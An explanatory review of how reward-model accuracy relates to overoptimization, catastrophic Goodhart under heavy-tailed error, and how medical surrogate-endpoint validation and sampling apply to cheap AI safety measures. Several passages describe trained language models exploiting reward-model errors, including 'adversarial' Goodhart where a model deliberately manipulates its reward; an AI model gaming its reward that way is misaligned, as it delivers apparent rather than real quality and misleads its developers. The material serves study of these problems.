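Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that covers any pattern of errors. Rank a language model's possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at percentile u. The expected quality of the response that best-of-N picks is

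V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The weight N·u^(N−1) is concentrated near u = 1. Best-of-64 picks a response from the top 1% about 47% of the time and from the bottom 90% only 0.1% of the time. So accuracy on random pairs depends mostly on responses that best-of-64 almost never picks.

Reinforcement learning can search much further, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring responses more likely. To stop the model drifting too far, developers usually subtract a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence*,

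KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training. The KL divergence is zero if training changes nothing. If the penalty has weight β and r(y) is the reward, the best possible trade-off makes π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the original model gives a certain response once in 100,000 times, and its reward is 10β higher than the reward that all other responses share. After ideal training, the model gives that response about 18% of the time. A validation sample of 10,000 random responses from the original model would have a 90% chance of not containing it.

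### Overoptimization

The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people rate every response at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each one, and used the gold model to check whether the responses were really improving.

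The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimization*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score by

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it erodes (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples, while losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the divergence keeps growing as training continues.

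Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, did better. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection. That would support choosing reward models by benchmark score, but the ones tested differed only in size and amount of data.

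Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with a classification of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which has four types:

- *Regressional*: the reward is true quality plus random noise, so the highest scores are partly luck.
- *Extremal*: a pattern in the reward model's training data breaks down at extreme values. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point.
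- *Causal*: a feature accompanies quality without producing it. If informative answers tend to be long, making an answer longer doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: the trained model deliberately manipulates the reward.

When noise is normally distributed, regressional errors make the gain in quality smaller than the reward suggests, but quality still rises with reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in quality mainly to extremal errors. They considered their models too weak to produce adversarial errors and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can. That warning matters more now because today's models are far more capable than those of 2022.

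Later studies support parts of this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

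√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. It also means that a developer with few comparisons should stop early, because allowing K to grow well beyond ln M adds risk without adding quality.

All these studies use another model as the standard of quality, so they can show that a small reward model diverges from a large one, but they can't detect errors that both models make.

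### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well their benchmark predicts a reward model's performance in both of its uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

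The benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. Picking from 16 responses is a mild search, with a KL divergence of only 1.8, and the responses all come from an unchanged language model. The wide range of quality among the reward models probably also raised the correlation.

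The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced weaker results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced little improvement because of these mismatches. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results, and advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

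Their results may understate how much the reward models differed. They report the best intermediate checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, so a run that improved and then collapsed would look like a success. A developer with a good independent test can also stop at the best checkpoint, but that test is the expensive measurement that benchmark accuracy was supposed to replace.

Frick and colleagues used human votes as the final standard. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of nine reward models, using *direct preference optimization*, in which the reward model labels a fixed set of responses and the language model learns from those labels. They then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. Five of the nine scored above the original Llama model, and the other four scored slightly below it, within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with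 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated language model.

The best predictor of the votes was accuracy on individual pairs of responses, with a linear correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues also checked whether each reward model could rank 20 well-known chatbots in the same order as human voters did. The rho and tau from that check had almost no correlation with the training results. A reward model can rank chatbots well because its errors on individual responses average out, but training uses its scores for individual responses.

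### The same accuracy with opposite results

Two reward models with almost identical accuracy can have very different effects on the models they are used to train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two *generative* reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing the better response. The researchers used each one to train a copy of Qwen3-8B.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
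|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Effect on the trained model | Continued improvement | Collapse in quality |

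The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

The unsound reasons are a plausible explanation. In Lai and colleagues' example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. The benchmark counts a reward model as correct if it prefers the first response, even if it does so because of the bullet points. As long as good responses have both features, benchmark accuracy doesn't show which one the reward model favors. During training, though, the language model can learn to add bullet points without any sympathy, because formatting is easier to produce.

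Lai and colleagues propose a stricter score that counts a choice as correct only if its reasons are also sound. Across the reward models they trained with, this score had a linear correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained model's quality, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38.

Those low figures come largely from the one collapse. In Lai and colleagues' results for the six other reward models, ordinary accuracy has a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.81 with the trained model's quality. The stricter score still correlates more strongly, at about 0.81 to 0.92, but the gap is much smaller. Benchmark accuracy was a fair guide among the reward models that worked, but it failed to identify the one that didn't, which is the more important error for a developer who wants to avoid a collapse.

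The stricter score has its own weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons for most of the data and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. A reward model's written reasons may differ from what determines its choice. The score also can't be applied to the many reward models that output only a number.

Lai and colleagues also observed a form of Goodhart's law when training reward models. When they trained Qwen3-14B to choose the right response, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The language model trained with this version scored about the same as before (an average of 59.4 against 59.1), so the weaker reasoning did no visible harm in that case. When they rewarded sound reasons too, the average rose to 61.7.

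### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Even perfect accuracy doesn't make a reward model a good teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this using *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the reward model puts the responses that a language model is likely to give:

Var = average of (r(y) − r̄)²,

where r̄ is the average reward, and both averages are over responses the language model would write to the prompt.

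The variance matters because each training step makes a response more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below, by an amount that depends on the gap. When all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gaps are tiny and the model barely changes.

Suppose a language model gives three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the responses in the same order, so their accuracy, rho and tau are identical, but the second model's scores have 2,500 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to Var^(−1/3), with other factors fixed. This lower bound is therefore about 14 times as high for the first reward model.

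In this example, a developer could solve the problem by multiplying the first model's scores by 50. Rescaling doesn't work if a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a language model usually produces and widely different scores to those it almost never produces, because the scores already cover a wide range. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their results don't just reflect differences in scale.

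Razin and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for any starting model, there can be a perfectly accurate reward model with which true quality takes arbitrarily long to improve by a given amount. There can also be an almost completely inaccurate one with which true quality improves quickly, because it scores one good response far above all others. The proof assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every response. The theorem shows only that such reward models can exist, and Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training.

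They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B with six reward models, using another reward model as the standard of true quality. One of the six ranked responses exactly as the standard did but gave them scores that were closer together. It had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance (0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others), and true quality rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a linear correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because there were only six reward models, one of them designed to demonstrate the effect.

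High variance doesn't make up for inaccuracy either. In a second experiment, one reward model had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest rise in reward but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched base models, although they didn't establish that variance was the cause.

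Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the N responses, however close together its scores are. This may be one reason accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than training results.

### When the highest rewards are mostly error

Low variance wastes computing time, but a developer can see that the reward isn't rising. Large errors at the top of the scale are more dangerous, because the reward then rises without any improvement in quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case by writing the reward as

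U = V + X,

where V is a response's true value and X is the reward model's error. Whether choosing responses with a very high U also gives a high V depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

An error distribution has a *light tail* if the probability that the error X exceeds x falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential, as it does for a bell curve. It has a *heavy tail* if that probability falls more slowly than every decaying exponential, so that e^(sx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. The power law P(X > x) = 1/x³ has a heavy tail.

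Kwa and colleagues prove two results about keeping only the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold t, and then raising t. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value.

- *Heavy-tailed error (their Theorem 5)*: if V has a finite average and its tail is sufficiently lighter than that of X, the average of V among the selected responses returns to its average among all responses. (X must also meet a condition slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.)
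- *Light-tailed error (their Theorem 6)*: if V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero, the average of V among the selected responses grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. The reward can be arbitrarily high while the responses are no better than the original model's.

Comparing a response of true value 1 with one of true value 0 shows why. The first passes the threshold t if its error X is above t − 1, and the second passes if its error is above t. The better response is therefore P(X > t − 1)/P(X > t) times as likely to pass.

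| Threshold t | Advantage of the better response, heavy-tailed error (1/x³) | Advantage, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 times | 110 times |
| 10 | 1.37 times | 15,000 times |
| 100 | 1.03 times | more than 10⁴³ times |

With heavy-tailed error, the advantage disappears as the threshold rises, because errors above 100 are nearly as common as errors above 99. The selected responses therefore have the same mix of true values as all the others. A response could also pass because its true value is enormous, but the theorem assumes that such values are much rarer than enormous errors. With normal error, each extra point of error is much less likely than the last, so true value makes up more and more of the difference.

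An exponential tail falls between these cases. The advantage is then the same at every threshold, and Gui and colleagues show that quality levels off above its starting point. They also cover true values with an upper limit, such as whether an answer is correct. Best-of-N then approaches the highest possible quality if the errors are normal, and returns to the original average if they are heavy-tailed.

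A KL penalty doesn't rule out catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose the original model's rewards follow the 1/x³ law, so one response in a billion has a reward above 1,000. If training raises the frequency of such responses to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If training instead raises the frequency of rewards above a million to one in a million, the average rises by as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They don't claim that training would usually find such a model, and they note that a reward with an upper bound prevents the problem.

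### Light tails don't guarantee safety

In practice, errors probably depend on true value, and then even normally distributed errors can make the highest scores misleading. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true value of 4 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with a true value of 0 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. The reward model then ranks a good response above a bad one 90% of the time.

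| Reward above | Share of responses that are good |
|---|---|
| 4 | 85% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 9 | 0.02% |

Mild selection helps here, but strong selection is disastrous. Something similar could happen if a reward model is less predictable on strange or broken text, which was rare in its training data, than on ordinary good answers. Gui and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the errors were largest for the worst responses. In some cases, best-of-N did worse than picking at random. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

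Kwa and colleagues give an example of their own. True value follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses with a true value between −1 and 1. Above a high threshold, nearly all the selected responses come from that middle group, because a large error is far more common than an exceptional true value. Quality therefore can't grow without limit even though the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every true value. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it is 1, because the best responses in the middle group need slightly smaller errors to pass.)

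They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. If so, looking at the distribution of rewards can't rule out overoptimization, because harmless and harmful errors can produce the same distribution.

### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the plots for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to search for text with an extreme reward, but it found no way to get a very high reward at a low KL divergence. The best text it found scored about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for ordinary responses,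 and was so improbable that producing it even 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

These tests measured the total reward U, not the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed total strongly suggests light-tailed error, because heavy-tailed error could go unnoticed only if a second heavy tail cancelled it out. Tail shape is also hard to estimate, and a few thousand ordinary responses are too few to show what happens in one-in-a-million cases.

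Two studies from 2026 add only a little. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, and its experiments on heavy tails required artificially transformed rewards. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail separately for each prompt and select responses more cautiously when it is heavy. But they rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. That is almost the opposite of Kwa and colleagues' definition, in which a few responses score far above the rest, so the heavy tails in *Best-of-Tails* are not evidence of catastrophic Goodhart.

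Gui and colleagues took more direct measurements by comparing high rewards with actual correctness. They used existing data with 32 responses to each prompt, from four language models, on five kinds of task whose answers a program can check. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, best-of-N rarely got worse as the number of samples increased, and only in writing code. This is fairly reassuring for best-of-32, but it can't be extended to larger searches, because a fault that affects only the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

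In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues made a reward model fail by changing its input. They had four reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, with and without the question. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, correctness peaked at four samples and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256. With the question included, there was no statistically clear decline. Removing the question also lowered correctness among the 1% of answers with the highest reward, from 5.4 points above the overall average to 3.1 points below it. The decline also disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so leaving out the question wasn't the whole cause, and a small change of format was enough to make the highest-ranked answers less accurate.

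### Worst-case scores as a predictor

If training exploits a reward model's weaknesses, the reward model's worst score should predict the trained model's performance better than its average score does. Frick and colleagues found some support for this. They divided human preference data into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. For nearly every metric they tried, the scores correlated more strongly with the final human votes on the trained models as they moved from each reward model's best category towards its worst. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80, close to the worst category.

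This evidence is weaker than it appears. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.96, so it is hardly distinguishable from the 0.77 for overall accuracy. The "worst case" is also a whole category of prompts, which can contain thousands of comparisons, so a reward model could do well in every category and still give a top score to one terrible response in 1,000. Frick and colleagues suggest that the language model exploits any weak area during training. But direct preference optimization gives it less opportunity to do this than reinforcement learning does, because the reward model scores a fixed set of responses in advance.

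Their own data include an exception. On programming problems with checkable answers, the reward model InternLM2-7B scored the correct solution higher only 44% of the time, worse than guessing and the lowest figure among the nine. Yet the language model trained with it came third in the human votes. Most of those votes were probably not about code, so its weakness there may have had little effect on the result. A reward model's worst score can only be a good predictor if the language model trained with it will be used, and tested, on the kinds of tasks where the reward model is weak.

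Gui and colleagues tested a related idea on single responses instead of categories. On half of the prompts, they measured whether the four highest-scoring responses were correct more or less often than average. If less often, they limited the number of samples, then checked on the other half whether the limit helped. Their measure reliably predicted whether it would, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. The failures were all in coding, where several reward models rank responses barely better than chance, so low ordinary accuracy was already a sufficient warning.

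Both results show that a single average over all tasks can hide a serious weakness. InternLM2-7B averaged 60% across Frick and colleagues' five kinds of checkable task but scored only 44% on code. The results don't establish that extreme responses need a separate check once accuracy is broken down by task. But neither study was well suited to finding such a need, since Gui and colleagues had only 32 responses per prompt in this test and Frick and colleagues removed unsafe prompts from their training data. Neither study measured whether a reward model's weakness at judging harmful requests makes the model trained with it more dangerous.

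## What evidence would justify dropping the expensive measure

Medical researchers have been replacing slow measurements with quick ones for much longer than AI researchers have, and they have formal criteria for doing so. A *surrogate endpoint* is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, used in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Trials that use one usually need fewer patients and less time.

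### Heart drugs that succeeded on the surrogate

Many people who survive a heart attack develop extra, irregular heartbeats, and those patients are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers tried three drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to take that drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate measure, irregular beats, while taking a drug.

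Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate so much that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs should have prevented, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

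The correlation between irregular beats and death was real, but it came from comparing patients who had many irregular beats with patients who had few. It couldn't show what would happen when a drug removed those beats and affected the heart in other ways.

### Prentice's criterion and its successors

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice turned this into a condition that researchers can examine in data. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

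P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate readings, learning which treatment the patient received shouldn't change the predicted outcome. This condition did not hold for the CAST drugs. If they had affected survival only through irregular beats, fewer irregular beats would have meant fewer deaths. Deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way.

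Confirming that a surrogate meets the condition is difficult. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, explain that researchers would have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and a statistically insignificant effect may only mean that the trial was too small. Other statisticians had suggested calculating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, but in Buyse and colleagues' ovarian cancer data the result was 134%, which is impossible for a true proportion.

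Buyse and colleagues measure two associations. The individual-level association is between patients' surrogate readings and their outcomes. The trial-level association is between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. One large trial can measure the individual-level association precisely but provides only one data point for the trial-level association.

The second example, a trial of interferon for an eye disease, shows the difference. Patients' change in vision at six months correlated with their change at one year (0.74, 95% interval 0.68 to 0.81). But the ratio of the drug's one-year effect to its six-month effect had an interval from −0.46 to 3.49. The six-month result therefore predicted a patient's one-year result well but was almost no help in predicting the drug's effect at one year.

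Medical guidance now gives most weight to the trial-level association. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) define validation as determining whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome. Blood pressure meets this standard for drugs that lower it. Across 123 trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure came with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Many other surrogates are weaker predictors. The paper cites a review of cancer trials in which the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival was 0.7 or less for 52% of surrogates. Only 23% reached 0.85, which some European guidance treats as high.

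The rate at which patients' kidneys lose filtering capacity is one of the strongest surrogates. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 66 trials, treatments' effects on this rate explained 97% of the variation in their effects on kidney failure and related outcomes. Taylor and colleagues also warn against applying such results to other kinds of treatment. LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for deaths from heart disease when patients take statins, but it seems less predictive for fibrates, another class of drugs that lower blood fats.

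### Testing whether a measure tracks changes

The same requirement applies to AI. If developers will use a cheap measure to judge an intervention, such as safety training, compression or a new filter, the measure has to track the changes that the intervention causes. A correlation across existing models doesn't test this. In the following invented example, a developer trains three models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests:

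| Model | Plain request succeeds, before and after training | Full attack succeeds, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, then 0.5% | 40%, then 40% |
| B | 4%, then 1% | 60%, then 60% |
| C | 8%, then 2% | 80%, then 80% |

The two measures have a rank correlation of 1 both before and after training. Yet training improves results fourfold on the plain request and not at all on the full attack. The results also violate Prentice's condition, because the untrained model A and the trained model C both comply with 2% of plain requests, but the full attack succeeds on 40% of requests against A and 80% against C.

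A proper validation would apply both measures before and after each of many interventions and compare the changes, so each intervention would count as one data point. Beyer and colleagues' comparison of training checkpoints was a small step in this direction, although it covered only two training methods. Kadadekar's study of compression also compared changes.

Technology companies already validate some measures this way. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that Meta uses to test proxy measures. One team wanted to know how product changes affected unpaid bills, which take more than 60 days to show up. A model that predicted non-payment immediately was imprecise about individual cases. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, its estimates of the changes' effects explained 82% of the variation in the real effects, and 23 of the 27 had the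 right sign. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality.) The team now uses the model to decide whether a change helps or harms, and waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact size of the effect. In CAST, by contrast, the surrogate predicted individual outcomes but not the effect of treatment.

The package treats this kind of comparison as unreliable with fewer than five past cases, and Darmon and colleagues consider the basic estimates stable with ten or more. Few AI safety measures have been recorded alongside a proposed substitute in even ten interventions.

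Some of the interventions also need to make things worse. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 80 product experiments from public data and found that the best early signals agreed with the long-term outcome on 98.4% of launch decisions. But launching was the right decision in 79 of the 80 experiments, judged by the long-term outcome, so a rule of always launching would have done about as well. An AI developer who validated a cheap measure only on successful safety training would have the same problem. Adding a few models deliberately made less safe would show whether the measure can detect harm.

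Developers could also borrow the *surrogate threshold effect* from medicine, which is the smallest effect on a surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true outcome. A developer could calculate how far a model's plain-request success rate must fall before its full-attack rate will probably fall too, and ignore any smaller drop.

### How many clean checks are enough

The cheap measure doesn't need to track the effects of interventions when a team only wants to sort a fixed set of items, such as last month's transcripts. The team still needs to know how many dangerous items the measure misses.

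Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 items and clears the other 99,000. The team takes the expensive measure on n cleared items, chosen at random, and finds nothing dangerous. If a share p of the cleared items were dangerous, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

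Suppose the expensive measure finds nothing dangerous in a random sample of 300 items that the cheap measure cleared. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous share of cleared items is about 3/300, or 1%. If 99,000 items were cleared, up to 990 of them could still be dangerous. If 200 of the 1,000 flagged items are dangerous, the cheap measure might have caught only 200 of 1,190 dangerous items.

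| Clean checks | Missed cases still possible | Lowest share of dangerous items caught, if 200 were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 17% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 67% |
| 30,000 | about 10 | 95% |

Limiting the missed cases to ten therefore takes about 30,000 checks, or nearer 24,000 once we account for the checks covering a sizeable share of the 99,000 items. At half an hour of computing each, 30,000 checks would occupy one machine for about 20 months, compared with nearly six years for measuring all 100,000 items. The saving is much greater if the result also applies to later batches, but for that the new items must resemble the old ones.

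Finding a missed case raises the limit. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one miss and 6.3 after two, so with one miss in 300 checks, up to about 1,560 cleared items could be dangerous. A team that stops checking at the first miss, fixes it and then counts only the clean checks will understate the danger.

### Sampling by score band

Random checks find few dangerous items, so a researcher can learn more from the same number by dividing the items into bands by cheap score and checking a larger share of the suspicious ones. To estimate the total, the researcher multiplies the share found dangerous in each band by the size of the band:

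estimated total = Σ (items in band) × (dangerous items found) / (items checked).

Here is a possible result for the same 100,000 items:

| Band | Items | Checked | Dangerous items found | Estimated dangerous items in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 900 | 9 | 90 |
| Low scores | 90,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The 2,000 checks find 49 dangerous items, whereas a simple random sample of that size would find about six on average. The reweighted estimate is 290 dangerous items in 100,000, or 0.29%. Without reweighting, the researcher would report 49 in 2,000, or 2.45%, overstating the rate more than eightfold. A rank correlation or AUROC calculated from such a sample needs the same weights.

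The low band still causes most of the uncertainty. By the rule of three, 900 clean checks are consistent with up to 300 dangerous items among those 90,000. The flagged band contains 69% of the estimated total, but only 34% if those 300 exist. Score bands work well when danger mostly rises with the cheap score, but they don't help much with dangerous items that the score rates low, so the low band should always be sampled.

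Meta's attempt to measure scams on a messaging platform shows how much reweighting can matter. Experts reviewed about 42,000 accounts, mostly from a queue where suspicious accounts were far more common than on the platform as a whole, and labelled 31.9% of them as scams. After Darmon and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the estimate fell to 3.0%. The three cheap measures also looked much worse. One had agreed closely with the experts on the unweighted sample, but after reweighting it detected only 17.3% of scams. The other two detected about 30%, and Meta rejected all three.

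Even the 3.0% is uncertain. Researchers know the weights exactly when they choose how many items to check in each band, but Darmon and colleagues had to rely on a few heavily weighted accounts to represent most of the platform. Kish's *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the number of items each check represents, is one measure of this problem. In the example above, the effective sample size of 2,000 checks is about 1,100. In the scam data, it was too low for Darmon and colleagues to trust the correction fully.

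### Sending suspicious items to the expensive measure

A team can keep the expensive measure for a limited number of items and use the cheap measure to choose which ones, as Kadadekar's refusal-wording screen did for compressed models.

For this use, the most informative result is the share of dangerous items caught at a fixed checking budget. In the score-band example, checking the 1,000 highest-scoring items would catch an estimated 69% of the dangerous ones. Checking the top 10,000 would also catch the 90 dangerous items just below the threshold. A team can compare two cheap measures this way, and the better one may depend on the budget. Calculating the share requires an estimate of the total number of dangerous items, including those with low scores, so the team still needs random checks in the low band.

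Teams can build those checks into everyday use. A service that receives 100,000 items a day and has capacity for 1,000 expensive checks could use 900 on the most suspicious items and 100 on a random sample of the rest. After 300 days it would have 30,000 random checks. If all were clean, it could conclude that at most about one in 10,000 cleared items was dangerous.

After ten clean days, though, the upper limit would be three in 1,000, or about 300 missed items a day. A long clean record would also help an attacker who found a blind spot after the first 200 days, because the earlier checks could not have detected the new attack. Random checks should therefore continue as long as the correlate is in use, and recent results should count most.

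### Correcting a cheap estimate with a small expensive sample

If the goal is to estimate how often a failure occurs, a researcher can take the cheap measure on everything and use a small expensive sample to correct its average error. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The estimator, as Darmon and colleagues give it, is

estimate = cheap rate on all items + (expensive rate on sample − cheap rate on sample).

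Suppose a judge flags 14% of 100,000 replies as harmful. People then read 500 random replies and find 45 harmful ones (9%), while the judge flags 65 of the same 500 (13%). The judge overstated the rate by 4 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 14 + (9 − 13) = 10%.

The correction also gives a margin of error. If the judge and the people agreed that 40 replies were harmful, they disagreed on 30, and the 95% interval is 10% plus or minus 2.1 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 9% plus or minus 2.5 points, so the judge adds about as much information as 190 more human labels would.

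A researcher can do better by giving the judge's figures a weight, β:

estimate = expensive rate on sample + β × (cheap rate on all items − cheap rate on sample).

Setting β to 1 gives the first formula again. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 9.6% and makes the 500 labels as informative as about 1,000. In general, with the best weight and many cheap scores, each expensive measurement is as informative as 1/(1 − r²) expensive measurements used alone, where r is the linear correlation between the two measures across items.

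| Correlation across items | What 500 expensive measurements are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 5,100 |
| 0.71 (the example) | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | about 670 |
| 0.15 | about 510 |

With a corrected estimate, a high correlation justifies a large saving. The estimate remains unbiased even if the correlation is low, so a poor cheap measure only makes it less precise. Darmon and colleagues prove that if the cheap measure is already unbiased, the unweighted correction only adds noise, but a team can't know the measure is unbiased without an expensive sample.

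The guarantee depends on the sample being representative. In the scam data, prediction-powered inference changed one cheap estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still about 3.5 times the reweighted figure of 3.0%. The method corrected the cheap measure's errors on the accounts in the review queue, which were unlike the rest.

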